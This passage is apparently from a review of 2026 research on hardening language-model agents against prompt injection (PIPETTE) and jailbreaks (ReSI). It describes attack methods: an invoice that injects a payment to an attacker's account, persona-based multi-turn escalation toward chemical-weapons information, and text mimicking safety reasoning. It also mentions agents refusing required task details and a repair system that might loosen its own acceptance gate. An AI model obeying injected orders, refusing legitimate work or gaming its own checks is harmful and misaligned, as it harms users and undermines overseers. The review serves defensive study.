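Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains an order to send money to another account. If the first part of the correct account number has a probability of 0.6 after the first note and 0.1 after the second, $r_{\text{tok}}$ is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. With $b = 0$, the agent gets an extra 0.18 for writing it. If the attacker's account number has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.8, $r_{\text{tok}}$ is −4.38. The limit raises this to −2, and the agent loses 0.2 for writing that number. The agent therefore learns to use the correct account number from the invoice and ignore the attacker's.

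RETA shows why this might help. Among its failures, He and colleagues found some agents that had correctly identified an order as untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. Others refused to use details that the user's task required, because those details came from outside. A score for each token can correct both mistakes where they happen.

### How the complete system performed

He and colleagues trained four models with both halves of PIPETTE and tested them on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated agent tasks. The static columns show the average over five attacks, and each cell gives the result before and after training. A dash marks a result omitted from the comparison.

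| Model | AgentDojo, static | ASB, static | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | – → 0.7% | – | – | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 6.3% → 0.5% | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 0.6% | 40% → 2.5% | 70% → 5% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 22.3% → 1.8% | 50% → 5% | 92.5% → 10% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

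These large improvements came with almost no loss of ordinary usefulness. The last column changes by three tasks out of 97 for Qwen3-4B and by one for each of the other models, so its apparent gains are too small to mean much. The adaptive results do not include Qwen3-4B, the model with the striking result of 19 against 11.

Under static attack on AgentDojo, the trained Qwen3-4B agent finished 57.9% of users' tasks, up from 44.5%. Filters did much worse. PromptGuard stopped nearly all ChatInject attacks, but it discards any email or document it flags in full, and the agent finished only 16.2% of tasks. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, let through 1.7% of static attacks on average, but its agent finished 37.1% of tasks.

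Adaptive attacks lowered PIPETTE's task completion with Qwen3.6-27B from 97.5% to 87.5% under TAP and to 90% under genetic search. SecOPD, a rival training method, kept completion above 92%, but genetic search succeeded against it on 30% of tasks, compared with 5% for PIPETTE. For most users, PIPETTE would offer the better trade-off. The two methods had almost the same attack success rate in the static tests, so those tests alone would not have shown the difference.

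The comparison with Meta SecAlign on Llama is less reliable. In November, He and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign completed 29.9% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 40.2% for the undefended agent. In their June paper, Meta SecAlign completed 46.4% of the same 97 tasks and the undefended agent 48.5%. Some detail of the set-up evidently affects the results a great deal, and it may account for part of PIPETTE's advantage in usefulness.

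An ablation on Qwen3-4B shows what each part of the defensive training adds. ChatInject succeeded 46.2% of the time before training. Training with $r_{\text{def}}$ alone cut this to 3.6%, adding the two written checks cut it to 2.4%, and adding the token scores cut it to 1.4%. The checks had a much larger effect on users' tasks, raising completion under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. The token scores mainly helped with ordinary tasks, where the agent completed four more out of 97. ChatInject is a static attack, so the ablation doesn't show which part protects the agent against attackers who adapt.

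### One pass through the loop

He and colleagues ran the loop once. Their attacker collected injections against the undefended agent, and they trained the agent on those injections and tested it with new attacks. They did not rerun the attacker on the hardened agent to find its remaining weaknesses, and they acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after training.

Their reason is that the hardened agent resists so many attacks that a new attacker might get too few successes to learn from. But PISmith gives extra weight to rare successes to address this problem, and genetic search still beat the hardened GPT-OSS-20B on four of the 40 tasks. Those four attacks would be an obvious place to start a second round.

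The final test was also fairly undemanding in some respects. The model writing the adaptive attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and it lacked the kind of inside knowledge that had helped attackers against MELON. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's two checks could try to disguise an order as a necessary step in the user's task, for example by claiming that a payment will fail unless the agent first "verifies" another account.

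The practice tasks also resembled the test in some ways. They came from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo, so the two share email and banking tools and some of the same attacker goals, such as moving money to an outside account. Even a perfect score on 40 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7% on tasks of this kind.

The easiest lesson for a developer to apply is to count the different strategies in a collection of attacks, as well as the successes, before training on it. Zorz points out that a vendor that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may have found the same attack thousands of times.

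## ReSI: automating the choice of repair

To find out which collection of attacks made better training material, He and colleagues had to train an agent on each one. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, makes that comparison routine. After each round of attack, an automated system tests combinations of attacks and training methods on a small scale. It then runs full training with the most promising combinations and keeps a result only if it passes a fixed set of checks.

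ReSI (Recursive Safety Improvement) comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which also produced RvB, and deals only with jailbreaks. After one to three rounds, all four models in the study resisted a difficult conversational attack better than the frontier models (the leading developers' most capable models) used for comparison. The study is much less clear about which part of the method produced this result.

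### Three stages in each round

1. Three automated attackers work through WildJailbreak's training requests and attack the current model. One is MAGIC's attacker. *DARWIN* (2026) describes another, which keeps a growing pool of strategies and combines them. The third comes from Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*. It starts with 16 ways of rewriting a request, such as encoding it or presenting it as fiction, and develops new ones from its failures. ReSI keeps an attack only if GPT-4o gives the model's answer the worst score on a five-point scale.
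2. ReSI pairs each attacker with each of three training methods and gives every pair a short training run on 512 successful attacks. It ranks the pairs by how far they reduce attack success on requests kept out of training. One pair with a modest result may get a second trial with 2,048 attacks. The best two pairs go on to the next stage.
3. ReSI trains the model in full on all the successful attacks from each chosen source, then checks the result. If it fails, the system can revise the training up to three times.

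The revisions follow fixed rules. If safety hardly improves, ReSI adds attacks from a second source. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI adds harmless ones that use the same disguises as the attacks. If the model gets worse at following instructions, ReSI adds ordinary tasks, lowers the learning rate or shortens the training. It can also continue with reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chooses among the permitted revisions and explains its choices. Ordinary software runs the training and the checks. The system cannot invent a new training method, so this is closer to searching a list of options than to "automated research", the term Zheng and colleagues use.

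### What a recipe contains

Each candidate repair is a "recipe" with four parts:

$$\rho = (\alpha,\, m,\, \lambda,\, h)$$

The first part, $\alpha$, sets what share of each attacker's successes to use. The training method is $m$. One method trains the model to give suitable answers to matched harmful and harmless requests, another trains it to criticise its own answers against safety rules, and a third uses reinforcement learning. The settings $h$ include the learning rate and the number of training steps.

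The data mixture $\lambda$ gives the shares of new safety examples, examples replayed from earlier safety training, and general tasks. In the third round for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 8,400 training examples consisted of 5,040 new safety examples, 1,680 replayed ones and 1,680 general tasks:

$$\lambda = \left(\tfrac{5040}{8400},\, \tfrac{1680}{8400},\, \tfrac{1680}{8400}\right) = (0.6,\, 0.2,\, 0.2)$$

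The replayed examples are meant to stop the model from forgetting earlier repairs, and the general tasks are meant to preserve its ordinary abilities. About 80% of the new safety examples were harmless requests, whereas 81% of those in the first two rounds had been harmful. Presumably the model had begun to refuse too much, which a fixed training mixture would not have corrected.

### The acceptance gate

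Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_t$ the current one and $M'$ a candidate to replace it. ReSI accepts the candidate only if:

$$\text{ASR}(M') < \text{ASR}(M_t), \qquad C(M') \ge C(M_0) - 3, \qquad I(M') \ge I(M_0) - 3$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $C$ is the percentage of harmless requests that the model fully answers, and $I$ is the percentage of instructions it follows. If several candidates pass, ReSI keeps the one with the largest safety gain.

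The last two limits are measured against the original model so that small losses can't add up over successive updates. Suppose the original answers 96% of harmless requests. If each new model only had to stay within three points of the previous one, the figure could fall to 93%, 90% and 87% in three rounds, and to 66% in ten, without any update breaking the rule. Measuring against the original keeps the floor at 93% in every round.

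In the second round for Qwen3.6-27B, the gate rejected a candidate produced by full training on attacks from JailbreakSkill. The candidate passed 92% of a set of instruction-following prompts, down from 98% for the original model. ReSI then used the rejected candidate as the starting point for reinforcement learning. It accepted the version produced after 20 steps, which passed 96% of the prompts and reduced the success rate of H-CoT, an attack that inserts text resembling the model's own safety reasoning, from 26% to 4%.

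In the same case, the short trial predicted the result of full training poorly, which casts some doubt on such trials. H-CoT succeeded 16% of the time after the short training run and 26% of the time after full training. The cause of the difference is unclear because both the data and the number of updates had changed.

The gate also relies on small samples. By default it uses 50 harmless requests, so each one is worth two points and the three-point limit allows just one extra refusal. Suppose the original model refuses none of them and a candidate has a 5% chance of refusing each. The chance that it refuses at most one is:

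$$0.95^{50} + 50 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{49} \approx 0.28$$

A model that breaks the limit would therefore pass more than a quarter of the time. ReSI may check several candidates in a round, which raises the chance that a bad one passes.

The gate allows some drift in safety, though it prevents drift on other measures. Once fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed, ReSI judges safety by H-CoT and lets each new model's WildJailbreak success rate exceed the previous model's by up to two points. These increases can add up until the rate reaches 5%, when ReSI returns to judging safety by WildJailbreak. Both tests use fixed requests, so a candidate faces no new attacks until ReSI has accepted it and begun the next round.

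### When the loop stops

The loop ends when no candidate passes the gate or when it reaches a round limit, three by default. Zheng and colleagues say that all four models stopped because no candidate passed. DeepSeek had three accepted updates, so stopping for that reason would have taken a fourth round, one more than the default limit allows. They may have raised the limit for that model, but they do not say so.

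The fact that the loop has stopped is weak evidence that the model is safe. The loop may stop while the model is still easy to attack because every available repair makes it refuse too much. As in RvB, a weak red team can also end the loop, since an attacker needs 512 successes to supply a trial.

Even when ReSI's final round fails, it begins with fresh attacks on the model that ReSI then keeps. The researchers should therefore know how often their three attackers succeed against most of the finished models. The results do not include these rates, which would be a useful addition.

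### Results on four models

The table gives attack success rates before and after ReSI. Safin-1 is the laboratory's own model.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 100% → 0% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
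| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 82% → 6% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

Mean X-Teaming success fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The average drop per accepted round was about 32 points for Qwen, 36 for Ministral, 20 for DeepSeek and 21 for Safin. Zheng and colleagues don't report results on these tests for each round, so the later rounds may have added a lot or almost nothing.

The next table shows what happened to ordinary abilities. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects.

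| Model | Harmless requests answered | Instructions followed | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.0% → 98.8% | 94.5% → 93.2% | 83.8% → 86.9% | 85.7% → 84.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.0% → 93.2% | 86.5% → 84.8% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.4% → 98.4% | 95.8% → 93.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
| Safin-1 | 88.4% → 85.6% | 90.1% → 88.3% | 72.2% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 79.4% |

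Most of the losses are small. The largest is Ministral's five-point drop on science questions, which the gate could not have detected because it does not test knowledge or reasoning. A developer who cares about an ability the gate does not test would have to add a test for it.

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, less successful run of ReSI, on a modified Safin-1 whose hazardous knowledge sits in parts that the developer can delete before release. The share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 95.2% to 86.8%, a loss of 21 requests out of 250 and nearly three times ReSI's default limit. The gate may have missed the loss because the sample was small. Alternatively, it may have used the unmodified Safin-1 as its reference. That model answered only 88.4%, so the measured loss would have been 1.6 percentage points, which is within the limit.

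### What remains after 31%

X-Teaming is the most informative of the four tests because it adapts during a conversation. In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a planning model invents personas and a path from a neutral topic to the harmful one. To get information on chemical weapons, for example, the attacker might pose as a museum curator preparing an exhibition. Another model writes the messages, a judge scores each reply, and the attacker rewrites a message if the score falls.

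Training alone did not adequately protect any of the four models in the ReSI study. The attacker could try ten plans of up to seven turns for each of 159 harmful goals, and a single fully harmful reply counted as a success. It achieved 27 of the goals against Qwen, 44 against Ministral, 60 against DeepSeek and 69 against Safin.

More persistent attackers would probably do better. When Rahman and colleagues attacked a safety-trained Llama model, their success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity with GPT-5, where X-Teaming succeeded 31.8% of the time with at most ten exchanges and 56.6% with up to 50. Effort alone produced that gap, which is about as large as the gap between the best frontier model in the ReSI study and the average ReSI-trained model.

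The count also leaves out some serious failures. An attack counts as successful only if the answer scores five, but an answer that scores four still contains clearly prohibited material, even though it doesn't fully meet the request. ReSI's own reinforcement learning gives no reward for a four. The share of attacks that scored four or five would better indicate the remaining risk.

On the other hand, some successes may be false positives. *SEMA* (2026) points out that X-Teaming stops as soon as its judge reports a success, so it sometimes ends with an attack that the judge wrongly counted as successful.

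### One judge and some familiar attacks

In ReSI, GPT-4o selects the attacks for training, scores answers during reinforcement learning, measures safety at the gate and grades the final tests. A model could therefore learn to give answers that GPT-4o in particular rates as less harmful, as MAGIC's defender may have done with its own judge. Zheng and colleagues report no second judge, although one could regrade saved conversations without new attacks.

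X-Teaming's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, the rate against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 37.7%. A stricter standard would probably lower the rates for ReSI's models too, and it could change the size of their lead.

The test attacks overlap with the training data to different degrees. WildJailbreak supplied both training and test requests, so those results mostly measure resistance to familiar attacks. HarmBench was not used in training, but Qwen and Safin already did well on it. The impressive-looking H-CoT results come from a test of 50 requests, probably the same 50 that the gate used to choose between candidates. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that these scores are not independent evidence.

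X-Teaming is the closest to a held-out attack, since it was not used in training or selection. Its content is not entirely new, because JailbreakSkill also uses role-play, fiction and historical settings. But X-Teaming uses conversations that gradually turn harmful, while JailbreakSkill rewrites individual requests, so X-Teaming is a reasonable test of whether the training generalises.

### Were the frontier models' filters on?

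*Safin-1.5* lists the scores of the four frontier models.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.90% | 0% | 8% | 56.69% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.35% | 3.25% | 24% | 76.73% | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.50% | 3.75% | 18% | 77.80% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.25% | 3.50% | 38% | 84.85% | 98.8% |

All four ReSI-trained models beat Luna's 56.69% on X-Teaming. Qwen and DeepSeek answered over 98% of harmless requests, so their lead does not seem to come from refusing more requests overall. Safin has a smaller lead and refused about one in seven harmless requests.

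Luna was the strongest frontier model in this comparison, but it is not OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Neither ReSI paper states whether the frontier models ran with their public filters. The researchers presumably reached GPT-5.6 and Claude through the companies' services, so some filters were probably active. Zhang and colleagues warn that scores for commercial models can reflect these safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI adds several layers of safeguards in production, but its new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity cover only Sol and Terra, not Luna. Anthropic's filters cover only selected kinds of harm, a much narrower range than HarmBench's goals.

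If the filters were on, ReSI's lead is more impressive, because its models resisted attacks without any. But three of the four frontier rates on X-Teaming, including Luna's, do not match any whole number out of 159, so the researchers may have dropped conversations in which a service returned no answer. If a filter had blocked some of those conversations, dropping them would make the frontier models look weaker than they are.

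### More rounds or a better recipe?

ReSI could improve a model by repeating the attack and repair, by choosing a better recipe, or just by trying more versions. In one round it can do nine short trials and up to 16 full training runs, and it keeps the best result. Zheng and colleagues do not compare it with a method given the same amount of compute.

Safin had only one accepted round, so repetition cannot explain its result. ReSI chose a version of A3, which trains on matched harmful and harmless requests. X-Teaming succeeded 43.4% of the time against the model trained with this version and 58.5% against one trained with A3's own procedure, so the choice of data and settings seems to have mattered.

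For DeepSeek, the search chose an A3-style method in all three rounds, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and changed only the data. X-Teaming's success rate ended at 37.7%, compared with 57.2% for A3 alone. Here the later rounds may have helped because they supplied new attacks on an already repaired model. The different data mixture in the last round could also have caused the improvement.

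The results for Qwen give both explanations less support. MAGIC, which does not search for recipes, reached the same X-Teaming success rate as ReSI, 16.98%. ReSI's version answered more harmless requests (98.8% against 92.0%), so the search may have improved usefulness more than safety. MAGIC did far worse on the other two models. On DeepSeek it reduced X-Teaming success by barely one point, which suggests that a single training procedure does not suit every model, or that this one needed more tuning.

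In the second Safin run, ReSI and A3 tied on HarmBench and H-CoT, but the model trained with ReSI passed 87.1% of the instruction-following prompts, compared with 72.5% for A3. This again suggests that the search and the gate are most useful for limiting side effects.

Two further experiments would separate the explanations. One would use ReSI's whole budget in a single round, with attacks only on the original model. The other would run the usual number of rounds with the same recipe each time. If the single round did as well as the full method, the repeated attacks would be unnecessary, and if the fixed recipe did as well, the search would be unnecessary.

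### A narrow meaning of "recursive"

In AI research, recursive self-improvement usually means that a system improves the process that produces its own abilities, so that each version gets better at making the next. Zheng and colleagues use "recursive" in a more limited sense for ReSI, where each accepted model becomes the target of the next round but the search procedure and the tests stay the same. GPT-4o, rather than the model under repair, chooses the training in every round. OpenAI's plan to train each new GPT-Red against its latest model is closer to the usual meaning, because the attacker should improve along with the defender.

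Because ReSI's procedure is fixed, outsiders can inspect the rules in advance and know that they applied in every round. But ReSI learns nothing about how to repair models. If adding harmless requests fixes over-refusal in one round and fails in the next, the rule stays the same in the third round.

Zheng and colleagues suggest letting future versions revise these repair rules based on earlier results. That seems a sensible next step as long as the system can't change the gate. If it could, loosening the limits might be the easiest way to get an update accepted.
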